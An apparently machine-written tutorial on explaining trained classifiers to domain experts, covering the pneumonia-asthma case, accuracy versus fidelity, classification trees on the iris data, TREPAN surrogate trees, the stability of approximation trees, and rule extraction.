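# Explaining trained classifiers to domain experts: trees, rules, self-organising maps and signal separation

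## Trained classifiers and what an expert wants to know about them

A classifier is a model, learned from labelled cases, that assigns a new case to one of several classes. Hospitals can use one to sort pneumonia patients by risk, and banks can use one to sort loan applicants. Many of the most accurate classifiers give an answer without showing what it depends on. This is awkward for a domain expert, such as a clinician, who has to act on the answer and knows the subject of the data but not necessarily machine learning.

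Researchers use three families of methods to try to explain trained classifiers to domain experts. Classification trees and if-then rules state conditions on the variables, such as "age over 80". Self-organising maps lay cases out on a flat grid so that similar cases lie near each other. Blind signal separation represents each case as a mixture of a few component signals. Experts can inspect the results of all three, but those results may describe the data, or a simplified copy of the classifier, rather than the classifier itself.

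### A small classifier and a neural network

Take two variables for each pneumonia patient, age in years and breaths per minute, and let x stand for the pair. A simple kind of classifier, logistic regression, gives the class "dies" the probability

p(dies | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −9 + 0.06 × age + 0.1 × breaths.

The numbers are invented. A patient of 50 who takes 20 breaths a minute has z = −4 and a class probability of about 0.02; a patient of 70 who takes 30 has z = −1.8 and a class probability of about 0.14. If the classifier predicts death whenever this probability exceeds one half, its decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the prediction changes, is the straight line z = 0, which passes through age 80 at 42 breaths and age 60 at 54. A hospital would choose a much lower cut-off, which would move the line without changing the probabilities. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues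 (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, treated risks of 1 to 5 per cent as the range that matters when choosing between home and hospital care.

An expert can read directly from this classifier that ten more years of age add 0.6 to z, whatever the breathing rate. A neural network puts a layer of intermediate units, the hidden layer, between the inputs and the output. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a smooth non-linear function to give the unit's activation. One unit might compute 1 / (1 + e^(−(0.1 × age − 7))), which is 0.12 at age 50, 0.5 at 70 and 0.73 at 80. The output unit then does the same with the activations. Training adjusts the weights over repeated passes through the data to match the outputs to the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

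*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes a neural network with 63 inputs, eight hidden units, one output and about 600 weights. Each input affects the output through all eight hidden units, and the size of its effect at each unit depends on the values of the other inputs. So no single weight gives the effect of asthma on the predicted risk. Cooper and colleagues saw two weaknesses in the method: a trained network is hard to inspect and hard to correct with medical knowledge.

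### The pneumonia case

Both studies grew out of a mid-1990s project on cost-effective health care, which was meant to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described what had happened to the network in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

The project tried many methods, including a rule learner, which searches for if-then rules that hold for enough of the training cases. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives two typical rules: a patient under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5 is at low risk, and a patient whose systolic blood pressure is under 60 is at high risk. On one of the project's datasets, the program also produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

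Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the team showed doctors the rule, they thought about it and said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals treat them urgently, often in intensive care. That treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A classifier that sent them home because of this pattern would have deprived them of the care that lowered their death rate.

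The neural network was the most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial, but the team judged it too risky and went forward with logistic regression. The logistic regression also contained the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that anyone could set to zero or make positive. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team could have corrected the network for asthma too, but had no way to find out what else needed correcting. For instance, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might rate pregnancy as protective.

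This reduced accuracy, which is usually measured here by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the bad outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Caruana and colleagues report that the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one dataset, and that the network led by about 0.02 on the other. The first pair matches the 2005 study, where the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774 on 686 test patients. The outcome in that study included severe complications and certain admissions to intensive care as well as death.

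The team probably gave up less by rejecting the network than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 with 1,200 training cases and fell to 0.774 with all 1,601, a drop that Cooper and colleagues thought might come from the way they selected variables. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly below the network. In the 1997 study, which used the other dataset of 14,199 hospital patients, the share of predicted survivors who in fact died varied by no more than one percentage point across the eight models compared.

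Nor did anyone show that the network shared the flaw. Caruana and colleagues wrote in 2015 that it had "certainly" learned the asthma pattern; in February 2017 Caruana was "pretty sure", and in the slides of a talk that August Caruana (2017) put "probably". The later wording is the better one. The argument is that the pattern was in the data and that a more accurate model would hardly have missed it, which is plausible, but it is an inference from one model to another. A direct test would take stored patient records, switch asthma from "no" to "yes", and see whether the network's predicted risk falls. (The records also held a count of each patient's diseases, asthma among them, so the count would have to rise by one.)

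There is some reason to question this inference. The 1997 study examined whether five of its models, including the network, made errors on the same patients. Each model was set to predict survival for 60 per cent of the test cases. At least one model predicted survival for 144 patients who died. All five models made this error for 33 of those patients, and only one model made it for 58. Models with nearly equal accuracy were evidently making different predictions for the same patients.

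In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients and fitted a generalised additive model. This model adds up one curve for each variable and a few terms for pairs of variables, so an expert can inspect every part. It scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern recurred, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The rule learner used in the 1990s had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had worried about it then.

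### Three questions that the case runs together

Questions about asthma and risk can concern the data, the classifier or the world. In the data, patients with asthma died less often. The team inferred that the network also predicted a lower risk when a record showed asthma. The doctors said that, in the world, a patient with asthma would not be safer at home than other patients.

The answers can differ even when every calculation is correct. Caruana notes that an insurer deciding how much money to set aside should use the asthma pattern, because it correctly forecasts deaths under the care patients actually get. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient should not use it. The 1997 study had data only on hospital patients, and Cooper and colleagues explicitly assumed that patients who were very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails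 for asthma. A trial that randomly sent patients home would settle the matter, but it would be unethical.

The difference between the first two questions determines what a tree, a map or a separation can explain. Suppose a table has one row per patient, with the recorded outcome in the last column. A tree fitted to this table describes the patients. If the classifier's answers replace the recorded outcomes, a tree fitted to the new table describes the classifier, though it may do so badly. This second tree is a surrogate, a simpler model trained to reproduce another classifier's answers. The same distinction applies to maps and separations. A map made only from the patients' measurements would look the same whichever classifier the hospital had bought, so it cannot explain any of them. To explain a classifier, a map or separation must be fitted using that classifier's probabilities or activations.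 The rule learner of the 1990s worked from recorded outcomes, so its asthma rule was direct evidence about the patients but only indirect evidence about the network.

### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness, comprehensibility

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's answer matches the true class. Fidelity is the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution, on which a surrogate and the classifier give the same answer. In the invented example below, rule list A comes from the recorded outcomes and rule list B from the classifier's answers.

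| Case | True outcome | Classifier | Rule list A | Rule list B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | died | died | died | died |
| 2 | died | died | died | died |
| 3 | died | died | survived | died |
| 4 | died | survived | died | survived |
| 5 | survived | died | survived | died |
| 6 | survived | survived | died | survived |
| 7 | survived | survived | survived | survived |
| 8 | survived | survived | survived | survived |
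| 9 | survived | survived | survived | survived |
| 10 | survived | survived | survived | died |
| Accuracy | | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Agreement with the classifier | | | 6/10 | 9/10 |

List A is a poor guide to the classifier even though it is exactly as accurate. List B is less accurate but a much better guide, because it repeats the classifier's mistakes on cases 4 and 5. Two models with accuracies a and b are both right on at least a + b − 1 of the cases, so two models that are each 80 per cent accurate must agree on at least 60 per cent of cases, and List A agrees with the classifier on only that minimum.

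Accuracy can mislead even as a measure of the classifier. About one in ten patients died in the test set used by Ambrosino and colleagues. Their most accurate rule set classified 89.9 per cent of patients correctly, but it rated 422 of the 451 who died as low risk. The clinicians wanted no more than about one death per hundred patients rated low risk. A rule set that met this standard classified only 44.6 per cent of patients correctly, because it rated thousands of survivors as high risk.

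An explanation is faithful if it shows what the classifier's output really depends on, and so lets the reader predict how the output will change when someone changes the input. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful. Suppose asthma changes the classifier's answer for two patients in a hundred. A surrogate that ignores asthma can still agree with the classifier on the other 98, but an expert who reads it will not learn about the one dependence that could lead to a patient's death (a later section discusses the arguments on this point).

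Comprehensibility is the ease with which a given reader can follow an explanation and use it, for instance to work out the classifier's output for a new case. It depends on the reader as much as on the explanation, and only studies with users measure it directly. Counting rules is an easier, indirect measure, and the rule learner scores poorly on it. The six rule sets in the 1997 study held between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. A doctor could therefore understand the asthma rule at a glance and still not know what the whole set would predict for a given patient with asthma.

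### Interpretation as a loop

Vellido, Martín-Guerrero and Lisboa (2012), in *Making machine learning models interpretable*, describe interpretation as a process with feedback. The analyst fits a model to the data, interprets it with methods suited to that kind of model, and puts the interpretation into the domain expert's language. The expert's response can lead to a change in the data or the model, and the process begins again. In the pneumonia project, the asthma rule needed no translation. The clinicians supplied the missing fact about intensive care, and the team could respond by changing a weight.

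Choosing which change to make is harder than the scheme suggests. For the network, Caruana and colleagues list retraining without the asthmatic patients, dropping the asthma variable, or relabelling those patients as deaths. They admit that relabelling confuses care with death. By 2017 Caruana held that removing such variables does not solve the problem and that keeping them in a model people can edit is better. A likely reason is that other findings, such as wheezing, partly identify the same patients. A network trained without the asthma variable could learn the same pattern from those findings, where nobody would look for it.

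The analyst translates the classifier into rules, each for a distinct subgroup of cases, and the expert compares them with existing knowledge in the field. Vellido and colleagues liken this to a hazard and operability analysis, in which engineers search systematically for ways a plant could go wrong. The aim is to check that the classifier uses the right variables in the right way. Asthma belongs in a model of pneumonia risk, for example, but the classifier gave it the wrong sign.

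Rules can also help to trace a surprising answer to an outlier or an artefact in the data. The 2015 additive model, though not a set of rules, gives an example of an artefact. Its curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and inspection showed that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The database stored both normal and missing values as zero, and 91 per cent of patients had a zero.

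Checking a classifier against prior knowledge catches only the errors that contradict that knowledge. The asthma rule stood out because doctors knew it was wrong, but they would have accepted a false pattern that fitted their expectations. Vellido and colleagues concede that interpretation relies on verbal and visual metaphors, which introduce subjectivity. They also group together methods that display the shape of the data and methods that turn a classifier into rules, and only the second kind allows this check. Rules learned from patient outcomes could warn the pneumonia team of a hazard in its data, but they could not have shown that the network was safe, even if every rule had looked sensible.

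## Classification trees, as classifiers and as imitations of other classifiers

A classification tree classifies a case through a series of tests on its variables. The case starts at the top, takes the branch that matches the result of each test, and ends at a terminal node, which assigns a class. Every route from top to bottom is an if-then rule, so an expert can follow any decision by hand. The tree has the same form whether it was grown on recorded outcomes or, as a surrogate, on another classifier's predictions.

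### Growing a tree

The iris data go back to a 1936 article by the statistician R. A. Fisher and are small enough to check by hand. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's copy, *Iris*, gives the length and width in centimetres of the sepals and petals of 150 flowers, 50 each from the species setosa, versicolor and virginica.

A tree-growing program tries every variable and every threshold, and keeps the test that leaves the two resulting groups least mixed. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity,

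G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²),

where pᵢ is the share of class i among the cases at a node. It equals the chance that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. For all 150 flowers it is 1 − 3 × (1/3)² = 0.667.

Martínez-Martínez, Escandell-Montero and colleagues (2012), in *Extended visualization method for classification trees*, used these flowers to grow a tree with two tests. The first test is whether the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm, which is true of every setosa and none of the other flowers. The second is whether the petal is narrower than 1.75 cm.

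| Node | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flowers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.667 |
| Length below 2.45 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length 2.45 or more | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0.500 |
| … and width below 1.75 | 0 | 49 | 5 | 0.168 |
| … and width 1.75 or more | 0 | 1 | 45 | 0.043 |

The program scores a test by averaging the impurity of the two new nodes, weighted by size. The first test lowers impurity from 0.667 to (50 × 0 + 100 × 0.5)/150 = 0.333. The second lowers the impurity of the remaining 100 flowers from 0.5 to (54 × 0.168 + 46 × 0.043)/100 = 0.110. The finished tree misclassifies six of the 150 flowers.

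The program picks each test for its immediate gain and never revises it. Some of these choices are very close. A width threshold of 1.65 instead of 1.75 would give an average impurity of 0.112 and the same six errors. At the top of the tree, the test "petal width below 0.8" separates setosa just as perfectly as the test on petal length, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Either variable can serve because both are strongly correlated with the species. The *Iris Plants Database* gives correlations of 0.95 for petal length and 0.96 for petal width. The tree shows that petal length is enough to pick out setosa, but a botanist would be wrong to conclude from it that petal width is useless for this.

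### Pruning

The program could keep splitting until every node was pure. For example, in the node with 49 versicolor and five virginica, a further test at a petal length of 4.95 cm would reduce the errors from five to three. Late tests like this depend on a few cases and often fail on new ones, so most programs grow a tree that is too large and then cut it back.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation to decide how far to cut back the tree. The program divides the data into ten parts, grows a tree on nine of them and counts its errors on the tenth, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing, to estimate the error for each size of tree. They then chose the smallest tree whose error was within one standard error of the lowest. With an error rate of 4 per cent on 150 flowers, a standard error is about √(0.04 × 0.96/150) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.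 The extra test at 4.95 cm improves accuracy by 1.3 points, less than one standard error, even when measured on the same flowers used to choose it.

*Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (Craven, 1996) gives the usual argument against stopping a tree's growth as soon as no test helps, which is that a test can achieve nothing alone and still make the next test useful. Suppose patients do badly if they take exactly one of two drugs and well if they take both or neither, with a quarter of the patients taking each of the four combinations. A test on the first drug leaves both branches evenly mixed, with an impurity of 0.5 as before. A test on the second drug then separates the classes completely, but a program that stopped when the first test didn't help would never find it.

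### Looking inside a terminal node

Terminal nodes often contain more than one class, but a plain drawing of the tree shows only the majority class. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues add a pie chart, which they call Sectors on Sectors, to each mixed node. Each class has one sector, whose area is proportional to the number of cases. Rings divide each sector into one band per variable, with the first variable innermost. The colour of a band shows the mean of that variable for that class, using a scale at the side. They acknowledge that the method becomes hard to use with many variables.

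In the versicolor node, the chart gives a mean petal width of 1.3 cm for the 49 versicolor and 1.5 cm for the five virginica. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that versicolor lies below 1.5 cm rather than below 1.75 cm. The public table allows a direct check. It contains two known departures from Fisher's article, but both concern setosa flowers. These are the 54 flowers in the node:

| Petal width (cm) | 1.0–1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
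|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versicolor | 28 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Virginica | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 1.5 cm misclassifies the 14 versicolor with petals at least 1.5 cm wide and the one virginica at 1.4 cm, so the node has 15 errors instead of five. Counting flowers of exactly 1.5 cm as versicolor still leaves seven errors, and no threshold on petal width gives fewer than five.

The suggestion fails because a mean doesn't show how spread out a group is. Versicolor flowers outnumber virginica in this node by about ten to one, so even at 1.5 cm, the supposed virginica value, there are ten versicolor and two virginica. The tree also lowers the virginica mean, because only virginica flowers with petals narrower than 1.75 cm reach this node, while the mean width for all 50 is about 2.0 cm. The mean petal lengths in the chart, 4.2 and 5.2 cm, are a better clue. They point to the test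 at 4.95 cm, although there was a reason to prune it.

Their second example is based on less data. It classifies 572 Italian olive oils into nine areas of origin, using the amounts of eight fatty acids in each oil. One terminal node labelled "Calabria" holds nine oils from Calabria, three from Sicily and one from South Apulia. The fourth fatty acid averages 73.52 per cent in the Calabrian oils and 71.03 per cent in the Sicilian ones. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues propose a new rule based on the midpoint, which classifies oils below 72.275 per cent as Sicilian and the rest as Calabrian.

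The rule rests on 12 oils, and the paper does not report how many of them it classifies correctly. Any two means have a midpoint, so this procedure yields a rule whether or not the regions really differ. The paper's stated reason for choosing the fourth acid is that its range is the widest in relative terms. But on the chart's scale, the class means for this acid differ by only 3.4 per cent of its typical value, the smallest difference for any of the eight acids. For the eighth acid, the difference is about 49 per cent. It would be more useful to compare the difference between class means with the variation among oils from the same region, but the chart does not show that variation.

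Martínez-Martínez and colleagues argue that reading such rules off the chart gives the benefit of a deeper tree without making the tree worse on new cases. But a rule found by eye in 12 oils is an extra split and carries the same risk as the splits that pruning removed. Analysts would do better to use the charts to decide where to look, and then count the cases.

### TREPAN: growing a tree on a network's answers

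The trees for flowers and oils learned from recorded classes. Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN, the best-known program for growing a surrogate tree, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, and Craven developed it further in his thesis.

TREPAN first runs the training cases through the network and labels each one with the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. It uses only the network's answers, not its weights or activations, so it works on any classifier that returns a class for a given case.

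An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows. If 300 patients divide evenly at each test, about nine are left at each node after five tests. A network can classify any number of artificial cases, so TREPAN adds them to each node as needed before making a decision there. In the first experiments it used at least 1,000 cases per node, and in the thesis 10,000. For a categorical variable, it draws values as often as they occur in the training data. For a numerical variable, it draws from a smooth curve formed by summing small bell curves centred on the observed values. The artificial cases must also satisfy all the tests leading to the node.

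TREPAN draws the value of each variable separately, so it can combine values that never occur together, such as "male" and "pregnant". As a partial remedy, it re-estimates the distributions lower in the tree if the training cases that reach a node differ significantly from those higher up. For example, among patients who have passed the test "male", the re-estimated frequency of pregnancy is zero.

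Most tree programs finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN always expands the node where the tree has most to gain in fidelity. For each node N it calculates

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)),

where reach(N) is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. Suppose 40 per cent of cases reach node A and the tree agrees with the network on 95 per cent of them, while 10 per cent reach node B and the tree agrees on 70 per cent. Then f is 0.02 for A and 0.03 for B, and TREPAN expands B first.

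To split a node, the thesis version first finds the single test with the largest information gain. Information gain is like the drop in Gini impurity, but it measures mixture by entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. The algorithm then tries to extend the test into an M-of-N rule (see the next section), which a case satisfies when at least M of N listed conditions hold. It adds a condition only if doing so makes a statistically significant change to how the cases are grouped.

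A node becomes terminal when TREPAN can be confident that nearly all possible cases there belong to one class. If every case so far has the same class, the number of cases it needs is

m = z² (1 − ε) / ε,

where ε is the share of exceptions it tolerates and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, the accepted risk of error. With both ε and α at 0.05, the values in the first paper, z is 1.645 and m is about 52. If a single case of another class turns up, TREPAN keeps the node open for splitting.

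The user also sets a maximum number of tests for the whole tree. In the thesis version, TREPAN sets aside some training cases, measures the fidelity of each successive tree on them and returns the best one. A last pass merges branches whose terminal nodes all assign the same class.

### How well the trees matched the networks

Craven tested TREPAN on six problems: finding protein-coding stretches of DNA, diagnosing heart disease, placing the stress in English words, recognising promoters (the DNA sites where the reading of a gene begins), diagnosing telephone faults, and predicting the party of US House members from their votes. For the telephone problem, the classifier combined the predictions of 20 networks. He compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that grows a tree directly from the recorded outcomes. The table gives averages over repeated splits of the data, measured on cases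 held back from training.

| Problem | Network accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | TREPAN fidelity (%) | Tests, C4.5 | Tests, TREPAN | Conditions in TREPAN's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein coding | 94.1 | 90.4 | 93.1 | 94.1 | 153.3 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 96.0 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Word stress | 87.2 | 80.9 | 83.9 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
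| Promoters | 90.6 | 85.0 | 87.4 | 89.1 | 7.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3 | 60.7 | 63.3 | 89.3 | 35.0 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Party from votes | 92.2 | 89.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 11.2 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

In the earlier experiments, Craven and Shavlik used no more than 15 tests per tree and reported fidelity ranging from 85.7 per cent on promoters to 95.9 per cent on votes.

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six problems, although the difference was not statistically significant on promoters or votes. Copying a network can give a better tree than learning from the true outcomes because the network supplies unlimited labelled cases and smooths over some of the noise in the records. But Craven chose these problems because networks did better on them than trees, so the results do not show that copying a network helps in general.

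Whether 90 per cent fidelity is high depends on what the expert wants to know. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on 10.9 per cent of cases, while the network was wrong on 9.4 per cent. On protein coding, both figures were 5.9 per cent. An expert using either tree to find the network's mistakes would find that the tree disagreed with the network about as often as the network was wrong. The heart disease tree is more useful for this purpose, because it disagreed with the network on 4 per cent of cases, while the network was wrong on 15.5 per cent.

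Counting only tests also makes some of the trees look simpler than they are. The promoter tree had about 12 tests, but these contained more than 105 conditions, or nine per test, while the C4.5 tree had seven conditions in total. Craven used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not ask biologists to read the trees.

Craven removed parts of TREPAN one at a time to find out which mattered. Expanding the tree level by level made hardly any difference, and neither did leaving out the re-estimated distributions. The artificial cases mattered a great deal. Without them, fidelity fell on the heart disease, word stress and promoter problems. When TREPAN drew their values uniformly over the whole range instead of following the data, fidelity fell on heart disease and word stress, and dramatically on telephone faults.

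TREPAN did best on telephone faults with no artificial cases, which raised fidelity from 89.3 to over 95 per cent. The variables in that problem depend strongly on one another. TREPAN drew them separately, so it produced combinations that never arise on a real telephone line and fitted the tree to the network's answers for them. The same could easily happen with medical records, where diagnoses, findings and treatments go together. An analyst can guard against this by growing the tree with and without artificial cases and comparing fidelity on real ones.

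Two further experiments showed where trees disagree with the networks they imitate. One network controlled the lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. A tree with only four tests matched the network's choice to stop or carry on in 89 to 92 per cent of situations, and most mismatches occurred when the network rated the two choices almost equally. The other network forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the mark. A tree with one test agreed with the network on "up" or "down" in nearly 80 per cent of cases, and further tests added almost nothing, because many of the forecasts were close to zero. Trading on the tree's predictions would still have earned about as much as trading on the network's.

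Near-ties hardly matter for a lift, but they would have mattered more in the pneumonia project, because patients close to the cut-off are the ones whose treatment would depend on the model.

### A diagonal boundary

A tree that tests one variable at a time can only produce boundaries parallel to the axes. Craven notes that if a network's boundary runs at an angle, no tree of this kind can match it exactly. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier outputs "high" when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1. Its decision boundary is the diagonal of a square. The logistic regression for pneumonia patients has a sloping boundary of the same kind.

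Cut the square into k upright strips of equal width. Within each strip the boundary falls by 1/k, and the best single cut on x₂ is at the middle of that fall. Between the cut and the boundary lie two small triangles in which the tree and the classifier disagree. Each has two sides of length 1/(2k) at right angles, and so an area of 1/(8k²). The k strips contain 2k triangles, which makes the total disagreement

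2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

The classifier's own rule is one short sum, but the tree that imitates it has two terminal nodes per strip, or 2k in all. The tree needs five strips and ten terminal nodes for 95 per cent fidelity, and 25 strips and 50 terminal nodes for 99 per cent. Each further halving of the disagreement doubles the size of the tree.

The ten-node tree has cuts on x₂ at 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, from left to right. The classifier labels a case with x₁ = 0.45 and x₂ = 0.52 "low", because the sum is 0.97. If x₁ rises to 0.55, the sum is 1.07 and the label changes to "high". The tree labels both cases "high", because they fall in the same strip and lie above its cut at 0.5. If x₂ is 0.35 and x₁ rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the case enters the next strip and the tree switches from "low" to "high", while the classifier stays at "low". Despite its 95 per cent fidelity, the tree is a bad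 guide to how a small change in x₁ would affect the classifier's output.

The rules that an expert reads off such a tree can also contain unnecessary conditions. For example, the path to the upper node of the middle strip gives the rule "if x₁ is at least 0.4, x₁ is below 0.6 and x₂ is at least 0.5, then 'high'". The condition "x₁ is below 0.6" is unnecessary because the cuts are lower in the strips further right, so any case with x₁ of at least 0.4 and x₂ of at least 0.5 gets the answer "high". An expert who relied on this path alone might think that a larger x₁ would put the answer in doubt, when it makes "high" more secure. For a case with x₂ = 0.95, neither condition on x₁ matters, because the tree assigns "high" in every strip.

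The analyst can easily check whether a condition is redundant by deleting it and looking at every terminal node that a case meeting the remaining conditions could reach. If those nodes all assign the same class, the condition can be dropped. Repeating this for each condition in turn gives a shorter rule that is still true of the tree, but it doesn't make the tree match the classifier more closely.

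*Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks* (Dancey, 2008) presents ExTree, a later program that also queries a trained classifier about artificial cases. Dancey evaluated it on 16 datasets and found that it could extract trees that were more accurate than trees grown directly on the data, while fidelity to the network remained high. A variant, ExLMT, combines the tree with logistic regression, whose weighted sums can follow a sloping boundary. In the diagonal example, a single logistic regression would replace the 50 terminal nodes, but the expert would have to read weights instead of yes-or-no tests.

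### Different trees from the same classifier

Because TREPAN draws its artificial cases at random, a second run on the same network can give a different tree. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) measured how much such trees differ. For each of eight datasets, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combined the predictions of 200 trees. They then built 100 surrogate trees of the same forest, each with at most six layers and each from a fresh set of artificial cases nine times the size of the training data. They made each artificial case by slightly changing the values of a real one, which keeps more of the links between variables than drawing each variable separately.

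On five of the eight datasets, all 100 trees were different. On the others there were 99, 93 and 70 different trees. The forest had not changed, so all the variation came from the artificial cases. Zhou and colleagues count two trees as different if they differ in any variable or threshold. This standard is strict, since trees with cuts at 1.65 and 1.75 would count as different even if the gap hardly mattered to a botanist. But a different split near the top of a tree changes which cases reach every node below it, so some of the differences are likely to be large.

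The fidelity figures did not reveal this. On these datasets, the surrogates agreed with the forest on roughly 80 per cent of cases or more, whichever set of artificial cases they were built from. Ordinary trees grown on the recorded outcomes, without the forest's answers, also agreed with it this often, and the methods did not differ significantly. An analyst who reports a surrogate's fidelity should therefore also report the fidelity of an ordinary tree.

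The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose is to draw enough artificial cases at each node to settle which split is best. They compare the leading split with each rival and estimate the chance that a new sample would reverse the order. The uncertainty in the difference between two Gini scores shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, n. If the difference is z standard errors and the analyst wants z*, the number needed is about

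n′ = n × (z*/z)².

Suppose the leading split is half a standard error ahead with 10,000 cases, and the analyst accepts a 10 per cent risk of a reversal (z* = 1.28). The node then needs about 66,000 cases. The number can become very large for two splits as close as the iris thresholds of 1.65 and 1.75, and no sample is large enough for exact ties. Zhou and colleagues stopped at 500,000 cases per node.

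With this method, the number of different trees in 100 runs fell to between four and 41. The most common tree appeared 86 times on two datasets, but only 13 times on another. Even a small chance of each split changing adds up over a whole tree. A complete tree with six layers has 31 splits, and if each had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same, the whole tree would stay the same only about 20 per cent of the time.

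One of the datasets that produced 86 identical trees came from a screening questionnaire for severe depression, with 88 questions and 836 respondents. The most common tree uses at most five of a patient's answers, so a psychiatrist could work through it by hand, and it agrees with the forest about 90 per cent of the time. Even on this dataset, some splits needed the full 500,000 artificial cases.

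Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the deeper splits reflected real structure in the forest, by checking at each node whether the forest's predictions varied more than chance would explain. In a simulation where one split was correct, the test supported that split in 497 of 500 runs and never supported another. In both of their case studies, on depression and on reoffending, the trees reached their maximum depth while the test still found real variation, so both trees left out part of what the forests had learned.

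If the tree makes the decisions, as in the depression questionnaire, it hardly matters that another run might have produced a different tree. Zhou and colleagues point out that it does matter when someone uses the tree to explain the forest, because a detail that depends on the random draw does not reflect anything in the forest. Their method controls only the variation that comes from artificial cases. They leave open whether a new group of patients would have produced a different forest, and therefore a different tree.

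## If-then rules extracted from a trained classifier

The rules in a classification tree have extra conditions because no two paths can apply to the same case. Rules written without a tree can be shorter, but some kinds are easier to misread because a single rule means little without the rest of the set.

### One classifier in four forms

In an invented example, a classifier predicts high risk for a pneumonia patient who has at least two of three findings: age over 80, low blood pressure and confusion. It predicts low risk for all other patients.

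A conjunction joins conditions with "and". Three conjunctions describe this classifier:

- If over 80 and low blood pressure, then high risk.
- If over 80 and confused, then high risk.
- If low blood pressure and confused, then high risk.

Anyone who meets none of the rules' conditions is classified as low risk. An expert can read each rule on its own, and it will still describe the classifier correctly.

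The single M-of-N rule "if at least 2 of these 3 findings are present, then high risk" replaces three conjunctions. The number of conjunctions replaced can grow quickly with the number of conditions, and a "5 of 10" rule replaces 252.

In an ordered list, the program uses the first rule that fits the patient and ignores the rest:

1. If 80 or younger and blood pressure is not low, then low risk.
2. Otherwise, if over 80 and blood pressure is low, then high risk.
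3. Otherwise, if confused, then high risk.
4. Otherwise, low risk.

The full meaning of rule 3 is "confused, and exactly one of the other two findings", because it applies only when rules 1 and 2 do not. Read alone, it would put every confused patient at high risk, including a patient of 60 with normal blood pressure, whom rule 1 has already classified as low risk. Rules further down the list carry more of these unwritten conditions. *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018), which presents a display of rules for domain experts, still uses ordered lists because they are quick to apply and avoid conflicts between rules.

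In an unordered set, several rules can apply to the same patient, so the program needs a way to settle conflicts, such as a vote. Six rules with one condition each reproduce the same classifier. Each finding that is present gives one vote for high risk, each that is absent gives one for low risk, and the majority wins. None of the six rules holds for every patient. For example, "if confused, then high risk" is wrong for the patient of 60, who has two votes for low risk. A random forest works in a similar way. A case follows one path in each tree, and the forest's answer is the majority vote (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2022, *VisRuler*), so an expert who reads one path sees only one of the votes.

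### Weights or answers

Decompositional methods extract rules from a network's weights. They turn each hidden and output unit into rules and then chain these together. Pedagogical methods, such as TREPAN, use only the classifier's outputs, so the rules depend on which cases the analyst runs through it. Decompositional extraction needs no artificial cases, but it works only for certain kinds of network, and its rules refer to hidden units, which usually have no names.

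The oldest way to extract rules from a network's weights is to search through subsets of each unit's inputs. For a unit that turns on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, the program can look for every set of inputs that guarantees this and write each set as a conjunction. A unit with 20 inputs has about a million subsets. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) report that Saito and Nakano limited such rules to four conditions in 1988 and still got more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

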